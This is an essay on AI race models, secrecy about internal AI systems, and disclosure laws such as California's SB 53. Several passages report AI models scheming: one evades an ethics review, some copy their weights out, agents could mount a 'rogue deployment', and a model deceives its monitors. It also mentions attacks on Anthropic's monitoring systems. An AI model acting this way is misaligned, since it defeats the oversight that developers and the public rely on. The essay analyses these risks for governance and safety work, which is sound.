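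Another version of the model covers races in which the loser can also cause a disaster. This is closer to AI, because every developer uses its own systems internally whether or not it is ahead. When both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, the level of safety that states choose in complete ignorance can fall by almost half, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets less of the benefit. The risk also rises in the other two information conditions.

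In these models, a laggard that knows it is far behind has little reason to gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, similarly finds that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. People may be less sensible than this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race tended to choose unsafe over safe development when they were losing. A laboratory game is weak evidence about how a company's board would act, but it is a reason to doubt that news of a rival's lead will make the company that is behind more cautious.

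### The missile gap

In all the information conditions that Armstrong and Emery-Xu's groups compared, teams that cannot see their rival still know the range of possible capabilities and how likely each one is. Real competitors can be badly wrong about their rivals' capabilities. In the earlier example, the leader has a capability of 1.8 and its rival 0.4. If the leader mistakenly believes that its rival is at 1.6, it will cut its safety to 0.2 and run an 80 percent risk of disaster in a race it could have won with complete safety.

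The United States made this kind of error around 1960, when it overestimated the Soviet missile force. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum, the agency forecast in 1960 that the Soviet Union would have 150 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. The Army and Navy expected 50 and the Air Force 200. In September 1961, a new estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet Union actually had four missiles, while the United States had 40.

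Secrecy on both sides prolonged the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union hid how few missiles it had. American spy planes had found no sign of a large force, but President Eisenhower withheld the evidence to protect the flights. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. This is plausible for its early years, but ignorance cannot explain most of the build-up, because the United States had corrected its estimate by late 1961 and still built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. American analysts then made the opposite mistake. The CIA admits in *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a history of its own forecasts, that they underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American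 force.

Other cases support secrecy. The American government had treated its own satellite as a low priority when the Soviet Union launched the first one, Sputnik, in October 1957. It launched an American satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, and there are too few of them to test it.

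AI companies are prone to the missile-gap error because they hear about each other's unreleased models through leaks and rumours. If the account of ChatGPT's launch is right, Altman rushed it because of rumours about a competing chatbot that Anthropic had no immediate plans to release.

### Why a slowdown needs checking

Competitors who fear a disaster could agree to take more care, but each would be tempted to cheat. Suppose the teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9 have an enmity of 0.5 and both promise complete safety. If they keep their promises, the stronger team wins and the weaker one gets a payoff of 0.5. But the weaker team could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.7 and win, which would raise its payoff to almost 0.7 after allowing for the risk of disaster. The stronger team knows this, so it has a reason to break the agreement first.

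An inspector can remove the temptation to cheat. If the weaker team gets nothing when it is caught, it no longer gains from cheating once the chance of being caught is above about 29 percent. Imperfect inspections can therefore work, but only if the teams let the inspector see what they are doing. The teams' own announcements are not enough, because a cheating team would make the same announcement as an honest one. Khrushchev's boast about missiles was also a disclosure, and it made matters worse because nobody could check it.

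Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the secrecy their model sometimes favours can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a race also encourages secrecy, so the two reinforce each other. It warns that officials who cannot bear to fall behind might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI.

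*The IAEA Solution* models a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can then have reason to keep the agreement without enforcement. But when the prize is large, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap between the two, so they would need a fair idea of the gap to tell whether a deal was possible.

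An inspector could examine a company's training runs and safety tests but tell its rivals only whether the company had kept to the agreement. The rivals would not learn how close the race was, so inspection would avoid the information hazard in the 2013 model.

### Four kinds of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, later considered openness more broadly. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes between openness about methods, capabilities, safety work and goals, because a developer can be open about one and secretive about another.

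He worried most about methods, meaning scientific ideas and source code. Publishing them lets more developers reach the frontier and shrinks the leader's lead. Suppose a system needs six more months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would have to let a rival overtake it. Epoch estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which suggests that a six-month pause could already lose a developer its lead over them. A close race also makes it harder for developers to accept safeguards that slow a system down.

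Bostrom thought this argument was much weaker for early research, which will have spread anyway by the time AI becomes dangerous. A developer could therefore publish at first and stop later. But if it keeps that option, its early openness does not guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI, which is one of the main reasons people favour openness.

He was less certain about capabilities, which include what systems can do and what developers expect next. Publishing this information helps governments and the public prepare, and may direct more money to safety research when it is most needed. It also makes it easier for a government to take over a leading project. As a reason against publishing, he cited the 2013 model, in which knowledge of capabilities can intensify the race even if it reveals nothing about how to build AI. His point repeats the model's argument, so it isn't independent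 evidence.

Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. Outside researchers can be especially useful for safety work, because developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, which they can test more directly. He also generally favoured openness about a developer's goals and how it is governed. Competitors who expect to share in the developer's success have less reason to rush, which corresponds to lower enmity in the 2013 model.

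The four kinds are harder to separate in practice. When Anthropic explained why it was restricting Mythos Preview, it had to tell its competitors that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems. A developer can avoid some of this disclosure by giving outside assessors the full evidence and publishing only their conclusions, although the public then has to trust the assessors.

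## The arguments over hiding internal AI systems

Developers have good reasons to hide how their internal AI systems work, but much weaker reasons to hide that a system exists or what it can do. Critics of secrecy argue that a model can harm people before anyone outside the company has heard of it. Several propose a compromise in which developers tell regulators or auditors what they keep from their rivals.

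### Theft and misuse

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the benefit of everything the developer spent on training and can strip out the safeguards. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explains that this risk is unusually hard to undo, because somebody could steal the weights for as long as they exist, even if the company takes the model off the market or stops its employees from using it. Secrecy can reduce the risk, since criminals do not look for a model they have never heard of. METR wanted more openness from developers, but it conceded in a footnote that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives "some degree of security through obscurity".

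Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks the most capable spies will find out about hidden AI systems anyway. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he compared secret AI projects to the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. If he is right, secrecy mainly hinders the thieves who would have had the most trouble breaking in.

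Protecting a model's weights requires guarded buildings, isolated networks and limits on who can copy files, but it doesn't require hiding that the model exists. A developer needs to conceal the details of its defences, and also its training methods, which a thief could use to build a similar model. It can publish test scores without revealing either.

OpenAI said it held back GPT-2 because of the risk of misuse, and Anthropic gave the same reason for restricting Mythos Preview. The risk is greater with the "helpful-only" models that developers often keep for research, because they comply with any request, including harmful ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists helpful-only models as one of the ways internal systems differ from public ones.

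A developer can prevent much of this misuse by withholding access. It has less reason to hide what the model can do, because possible victims are safer if they know. METR gives the example of an image generator without safeguards. People who know that it can produce a convincing photograph of any scene will be wary of photographs and less likely to believe a fake. Delaying disclosure can still make sense. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker before the public, and METR thinks developers could disclose dangerous abilities in a similar way.

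Kokotajlo would go further and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model a company still uses internally. A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* asked how he would prevent misuse, since companies do not share helpful-only models even with academics. The discussion turned to monitoring in which people would read roughly one conversation in 1,000. If 10,000 researchers each held 100 conversations a month, reviewers would have 1,000 to read, which a small team could manage. But if a researcher held ten harmful conversations, a random sample would have only about a 1 percent chance of including any of them, so the plan depends on software that picks out suspicious conversations.

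### Paying for research

A developer that sells access to its models uses the revenue to train better ones and to pay for safety research. If rivals learn its methods sooner, it earns less. People who worry about safety may also want careful developers to stay ahead of reckless ones. Kokotajlo used to hold a version of this view, fearing that openness would lead to a race won by someone who cut corners. He thought it best for "good guys" to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

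One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* thought its new proposals would speed up rivals a great deal, because published scores and employees who spoke openly would show rivals which research was working and help them raise money, and access to the models would let them distil the results. Another comment suggested that careful companies probably guard their secrets best, so a disclosure rule might hurt them more than it would hurt reckless ones.

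These are good reasons for a company not to be the only one that discloses. A commenter replied that a rule covering every company should be judged differently, by whether companies would spend more on safety if they were further apart. There is no general answer to this in the race models. The same commenter suspected that investors and people in the industry already knew roughly what was happening, and that secrecy therefore mostly kept everyone else from taking it seriously.

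The profit argument strongly supports hiding methods and plans. It somewhat supports hiding a model's existence when the news would reveal that a new approach works, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did. But a developer can report that an internal model is much better at programming without explaining why, and rivals who expect steady progress learn little from the report.

The argument also assumes that the developer will keep selling its best models. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) doubt that it will. They expect a model that can do the work of AI researchers to be worth more to its developer than the income from selling access, especially if customers include competitors. The company Safe Superintelligence was already planning to offer no product until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people.

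They illustrate the gain with a calculation. Suppose better methods normally let developers reach the same performance each year with a third of the computing. Suppose also that one developer has an internal model that raises this yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. It needs t years to make a normal year's progress, where

9ᵗ = 3

so t is half a year. If rivals continue at the normal pace, every month of internal use adds a month to the developer's lead. After six months it has made a threefold gain and they have made a gain of about 1.7, which leaves them six months behind. The example amounts to a doubling of the pace of research, which Anthropic did not believe it had reached by August 2026.

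A company in this position would need customers less and less. Secrecy would then protect its lead without producing the sales that justified keeping secrets.

### Figures that mislead

A developer might also argue that outsiders will misread whatever it publishes. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) favour disclosure in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, but they supply much of the evidence for this objection. Tests of long programming and research tasks are hard to run reliably, and the best models may be close to the maximum score. A company that reported a sudden rise in the computing power it devoted to internal research might alarm its rivals into doing the same, even if it had made no breakthrough.

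Detailed results can be uninformative too. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who studied OpenAI's tests of whether o1-preview could help someone make biological weapons. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of "high risk", and was not sure OpenAI could tell either.

The risk that people will misunderstand certain scores is a reason to publish those scores carefully, but it does not support hiding a model's existence or its safeguards. A developer can explain how it measured a result and let someone outside the company check it, and a regulator can ask what a number means. People also form opinions without figures, as they did over the missile gap and, reportedly, before the launch of ChatGPT. Companies already choose which results to release, so the public already sees partial figures.

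### What outsiders cannot check

METR argued that a powerful model, like a dangerous pathogen, can harm the public while it is still in the laboratory. Besides the risk of theft, employees could misuse the model, or it could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. Testing just before sale makes sense for a product that mainly endangers its buyers, such as a car or a toy, but a test before a model's public release comes too late to prevent employee misuse or unintended behavior. METR therefore wanted developers to test models before employees used them widely.

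Internal use of a model may be riskier than public use of a similar one. Stix and colleagues expect companies to leave out some safeguards that make internal models less useful, and to let these models read and change company code or start training runs. Companies also have less commercial reason to make a model safe for their own staff than for paying customers. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was no public evidence of what companies allowed their internal models to do. OpenAI has since provided some evidence. Its 2026 rules let employees connect approved models to its code and computer systems.

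Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They imagine a company telling a model to improve AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, and the impressed developers give it more freedom. Ethics reviews and legal checks then slow its work, and it finds a way around one of them. If training rewards the faster results, it also reinforces the evasion. Each step is possible, but all of them would have to happen without anyone noticing. When Stix and colleagues wrote, researchers had seen only incompetent scheming, in controlled tests.

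Later evidence made the worry more credible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the agents they used internally. METR concluded that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). This conclusion concerns what the agents could have done, and a small deployment is far from a catastrophe. But METR could reach it only because the companies gave it access to their internal agents.

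Developers can reply that they understand their models best and would be among the first victims of a failure. That gives them a strong reason to protect their own computers but a weaker one to protect other people's, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026. Outsiders also cannot rely on accidents to learn what is happening, and officials cannot ask for documents about a model they have never heard of. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee a model but can get it only through oversight.

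An outsider checking how a company uses AI internally has to know that a model exists, what the company allows it to do, and how employees monitor it. The training method matters less, and the outsider doesn't need a copy of the weights.

### Power in a few hands

Secrecy could also help a small group gain power unnoticed. Governments can see a company building huge data centres, but Stix and colleagues point out that an AI that improves AI software might make rapid progress on computers the company already has. In their example, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to such a model and gradually start using it for their own purposes. Corporate wrongdoing normally needs many people and leaves records, but this group could have the model do much of the work, and might eventually use it for propaganda, cyberattacks or a coup. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar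 concern and cite a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar.

Stix and colleagues mention a small example of private influence over a model. At one point, the standing instructions for xAI's Grok 3, called its system prompt, included an order to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this. Outsiders could examine Grok's behaviour and complain because it was a public product, but they could not do this with a model that only employees used.

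Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for judging whether a secret AGI is safe, while a similarly small group of executives and officials makes the big decisions. He thinks the company would tell the White House early to protect the project, because a president who heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already shared the secret would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

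A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argued that informing a president about a company's internal AI would only move the power from the company to him, because there is no reliable way to let humanity as a whole decide what a very powerful AI should do. Kokotajlo's answer is to inform many people at once, so that the knowledge isn't limited to a small group.

These scenarios require models much more independent than those of 2026, when Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research under human supervision. But some precautions are easy enough to take now. A company can record who uses a model and who can change its instructions, and let an auditor inspect the record, without revealing its methods to rivals.

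### Preparation and consent

Governments have little time to prepare for a new ability if they first hear of it when a product goes on sale. In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that frontier abilities typically existed for three to nine months before they were announced. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after six weeks of internal use, although the model may have had its abilities somewhat earlier. If officials need four months to prepare hospitals or repair vulnerable software, they would be ready before release if warned when employees start using a model six months earlier, but four months late if warned on launch day.

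Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, told Transformer that companies should disclose a dangerous ability soon after they notice it. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who later became a White House AI adviser, argued more broadly that deliberative regulation is "simply impossible" if neither the public nor many experts know what companies are building. To prepare, governments need to know what models can do and what developers expect to build next, but they have much less need to know the developers' methods.

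Hiding AI systems also raises a question of consent, because people cannot object to a danger they don't know about, whether or not it ever harms them. METR argued that developers of secret models put the public at risk without its knowledge, and that people deserve to know what a company is doing to reduce the risk.

In addition to outside access, Kokotajlo proposed that chief executives promise not to train AGI in secret. Once a company's models reached an agreed score, it would publish the best results of its internal models. It would also publish a safety case, invite comments on it, and let employees criticise it in public without asking permission. He estimated that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. For example, 10,000 outsiders would be 250 times as many people as a team of 40 inside the company, though most would work part-time and know less about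 the system.

Kokotajlo admits that publishing a safety case would leave decisions with the same small group, but that group would hear from a much wider range of people. Public pressure could also do harm. One commenter estimated a 2 to 20 percent chance that it would make companies' safety spending worse.

Kokotajlo stopped favouring secrecy partly because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could, whatever they learned about each other. If so, disclosure would do little to speed them up. But OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026, so companies do not always go as fast as they can. News of a rival's progress might have made those slowdowns harder to accept.

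### Telling regulators but not rivals

Stix and colleagues recommend "targeted transparency", in which a company gives detailed information to selected employees and government agencies but tells the public only in general terms how it governs its internal models. They would limit public disclosure partly to avoid making the AI race worse.

Under their plan, a company would write a system card before employees started using a model. An internal team would test the model, especially for scheming, and report to a separate board, preferably made up of independent experts. The board would decide whether employees could use the model and, if so, which ones and for what purposes. Government agencies would receive the system card, the test results and the rules for access. The company and the government would also plan together for an emergency.

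The plan draws on rules that require developers of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides to give authorities safety information. Kwon and Casper make a similar comparison with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Drug companies also submit their plans and results while trials are still under way. In these industries, regulators see some of the evidence before anything is sold to the public.

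Stix and colleagues addressed their recommendations to companies and mostly relied on them to cooperate. They suggested that governments could offer help with security or electricity in return. A company with something embarrassing to hide has less reason to accept the offer, so a voluntary arrangement may be least effective in the cases where a regulator most needs it.

The compromise keeps methods from rivals and lets someone outside the company examine safety, but it does less to satisfy the public's claim to a say. Kokotajlo wanted the public to know what the latest systems could do while the weights stayed protected, which is considerably more open than what Stix and colleagues propose.

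### Four kinds of information about internal models

Charnock and colleagues worked out in more detail what developers should disclose. Their definition includes any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's main computer systems, even if the public can use it too. Stix and colleagues had counted only models reserved for the developer. The broader definition is better for judging internal risk, because selling a model does not make the copy inside the company any safer.

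Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report how their internal models differ from their public ones, how the internal models score on a few tests relevant to AI research, and what share of the company's computing those models use. Outsiders could then notice a sudden improvement or a shift towards automated research. But these reports might also reveal a company's strategy, for example by showing that it had trained a new family of models long before releasing one. They therefore suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay. They would publish only a rough or rescaled measure of computing, and keep even that confidential if it might intensify the AI race.

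Information about usage includes the tasks a model does, how long it works without human direction, and how many changes to the training process an expert reviews. This information helps outsiders estimate how far a mistake could spread. Suppose models make 1,000 changes a week and one in 500 contains a serious fault. If experts review 90 percent of the changes and catch every fault in them, a faulty change will get through about once every five weeks. If they review only half, one will get through about every week. Rivals might learn of a new use for AI from such a report, and the company might look careless. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish general descriptions and give assessors the details. They concede that this would not prevent embarrassment if the assessors dislike what they find.

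The third category is safety mitigations, which include systems that monitor a model and tests of whether the model can deceive those monitors. Outsiders can find weaknesses that the company has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But publishing the details of such a system could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get past it. Charnock and colleagues would share these details only through secure channels like those auditors already use. They see less danger in publishing how a company trains a model to behave well, since that seldom reveals a specific weakness.

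Governance covers who may use a model, what the company forbids, how employees can report a problem and how often managers revise the rules. Outsiders could use this information to judge whether too few people control a powerful system. But a company that has to publish its failings may avoid looking for them. It may also point to a competitor with weaker rules to claim that its own are good enough. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors keep some reviews confidential, so that companies cooperate more freely. This helps with companies' reluctance to look for failings, but it does little to stop them from using weaker competitors as an excuse, and may make that problem worse by hiding how weak a company's rules are.

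Because a company could not answer every question at once, they recommend starting with four:

- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond
- how much of the training process human experts review

They consider these answers especially useful and see little downside to giving them. Their selection leaves out who has access to the models, which would be the most useful fact for anyone worried about a few insiders gaining power.

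Charnock and colleagues would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. This suits internal models, which a company can keep altering without ever launching a new version. It also covers models that never reach the public, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for less than 45 days before announcing it, so a scheduled report on a similar model could come after the announcement. Earlier notice would then depend on the requirement to report significant changes, and they leave open what counts as significant.

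They also admit that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, and that they did not estimate what reporting would cost. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later expose a false claim. That seems optimistic, because companies are trying to impress investors and reassure governments at the same time, and a false record exposes them only if somebody can get the evidence to contradict it.

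### Leaks, capture and lack of expertise

Every outsider who learns a secret could leak it. The additional risk is small if hundreds of employees already know the secret and six assessors join them, as Apollo's staff did at OpenAI. The risk may be larger if an assessor works for several companies, because a single break-in could expose all of them. Stix and colleagues suggest flying experts to a secure site from which they cannot remove information. A regulator can likewise read sensitive documents at the company instead of collecting them in a government database that spies would want.

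Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the company it oversees, is harder to prevent. An assessor that needs a company's permission may soften its criticism to be invited back. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for assessing risks, but that companies have given it access to models and free use of them. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies in its 2026 study, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it used.

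METR dealt with part of this problem by stating that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Readers who trust METR can therefore tell where secrecy limited the findings. Apollo's right to disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something serves the same purpose. Neither arrangement requires a company to let an assessor return. A law could require this, and public money could pay for the assessors.

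A government that wants a company's AI for its military or intelligence agencies may prefer to keep the company's problems quiet, as Kokotajlo fears. Confidential oversight by a single agency would do little to prevent this. Giving evidence of the problems to more than one independent body would make a cover-up harder, but it would also increase the risk of leaks.

The last objection is that regulators may not understand what they receive. Kokotajlo points out that a president lacks the knowledge to judge a safety case and may hesitate to consult many experts, since each one could leak the information. Internal systems are also hard to define, let alone test. Kwon and Casper describe models that call other models, change the code those models depend on and launch new training runs. An inspector who examined each model separately could miss a danger that arises only when the models work together.

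Rein's three weeks at Anthropic suggest that even one skilled outsider can find faults a developer has overlooked. But few people have both the skill and the independence to do this work, and AI companies compete to hire them. A regulator without such staff could receive an accurate report every 90 days and still not recognise a dangerous system.

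## Laws on reporting internal AI and the limits set by trade secrets

California law already requires some of the reporting that critics of secrecy want. Since January 2026, the largest AI developers have had to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the state keeps those summaries confidential. Another California law requires developers to publish information about their training data. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging that law in court, arguing that it destroys trade secrets and so takes property without compensation.

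### What developers publish voluntarily

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much developers choose to reveal. It uses 100 indicators to score whether a company has published particular facts, such as what it pays the people who label its data. The average score was 37 in October 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). It rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

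The last two scores are not strictly comparable, because in 2025 the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Adding these four companies cannot account for the whole fall. The 13 companies scored that year averaged 40, and the lowest score was 14. Even if all four new companies had scored 14, the other nine would have averaged about 52, six points below the 2024 average. The stricter indicators may account for the rest.

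Companies disclosed the least about their training data and computing power, two of the things OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. But the index rates flagship models, so a company could score well without mentioning models that only its staff can use.

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised public reports only for released models, though they also promised to test unreleased models and protect them from theft. The commitments carried no penalties, so Google faced only criticism for its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

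### What California's SB 53 makes public

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned some of these promises into legal duties. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

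The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of that. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, so the law can apply before the model is ready to sell.

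Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with no products would be exempt, however capable its models were. Safe Superintelligence could be in that position for years.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

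In its framework, the developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights, how it reviews risks before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it handles the risk that an internal model will evade oversight. It must follow the framework or face a penalty. The state can therefore enforce what used to be company policy, but the company still writes that policy and can make it easier to comply with by keeping it vague.

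The law also requires a report on each new model that summarises the developer's risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them. A system card meets this requirement. But the report is due only when the company deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. The law therefore seems to have required a report on Mythos Preview when Anthropic gave it to more than 40 organisations, but not on Model 2, which Anthropic kept for its staff.

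### What the state learns in confidence

Model 2 falls under a different part of the law. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. California has adopted part of the targeted transparency that Stix and colleagues proposed.

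The summary may not contain much information, because the law does not require developers to name each model, report its test scores or describe what employees let it do. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European rules specify what developers should disclose about internal deployments. A developer could summarise its assessment in a few paragraphs and plausibly claim to have complied.

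A quarterly summary, like the 90-day reports that Charnock and colleagues propose, can also arrive too late. If a company reports every 91 days and announces a model after 42 days of internal use, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, a scheduled summary will fall within those 42 days only about 46 percent of the time. The law also lets a developer set a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer notifies the office in writing.

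### Incidents and employees

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow and covers only four categories. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it.

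Under these definitions, it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the incident that taught the public most about its internal models. There were no reports of injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion. A break-in at another company does not qualify by itself, but OpenAI would have had to report the attack if its agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes.

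The state may also learn about a hidden model from an employee. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish staff responsible for managing these risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, or to prevent such reports by contract. These protections do not cover telling a journalist. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

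Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company earning $10 million a month from a product its rivals didn't know about would make that much in about three days, so the fines alone are a weak deterrent. Companies may worry more about bad publicity and a court case. Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for the penalties, and his November lawsuit against OpenAI shows he is willing to take a frontier developer to court.

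### What a developer may black out

Developers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without giving it away, and keep the full version for five years. For example, a company might publish its framework without the details of who can access its servers, and note that it removed them to protect its cybersecurity.

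No official has to approve a redaction or see the redacted text. The five-year rule preserves the evidence in case the attorney general demands it in a lawsuit, but he would first need some reason to be suspicious. He could also use the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk to challenge a redaction that creates a false impression.

The right to redact applies only to documents a developer publishes. The law contains no similar permission for the confidential summaries, so it is not clear that a company can cite trade secrets to leave something out. It can still achieve much the same result by writing a short summary.

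### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Charnock and colleagues list it with SB 53 among the laws that require confidential reports to regulators on internal AI use. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

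The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the most capable models at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, so GPT-4 would be above it. The rules for such models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined €600 million, far more than California's penalty.

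Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. Its Measure 7.1, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires a report on each model to cover "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This wording is more specific about internal use than SB 53's requirement for quarterly summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the European disclosures go directly to regulators, while California requires developers to publish their model reports. The Act also requires authorities to protect any trade secrets they receive.

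It is disputed whether the Act covers a model that a company uses but never sells. Most duties begin when a developer places a model on the market. The preamble indicates that these duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research and development before a product reaches the market.

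A developer could rely on both exceptions for a model that helps its staff with research. But if the model writes most of the code for the developer's commercial products, it looks essential to providing them. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes a memorandum in which the organisation set out the case for including internal deployment in the European rules, possible exceptions, and objections. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a developer has a reasonable argument for keeping a model out of the rules.

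| Rules | In force | Do they cover a model used only internally? | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 (voluntary) | Testing and security only | No report required |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Yes, through the framework and quarterly risk summaries, but with no report on each model | The public sees the framework; the state sees the summaries |
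| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Yes, through reports on internal use | State regulators |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Disputed | EU regulators |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | 1 January 2026 | No | The public |

### xAI's case against the training-data law

AB 2013 requires anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The law gives developers no confidential channel for this information and no right to redact it. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law covers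 systems released as far back as January 2022.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), described its datasets as trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The next day it posted a brief disclosure that, by its own account, revealed none of them.

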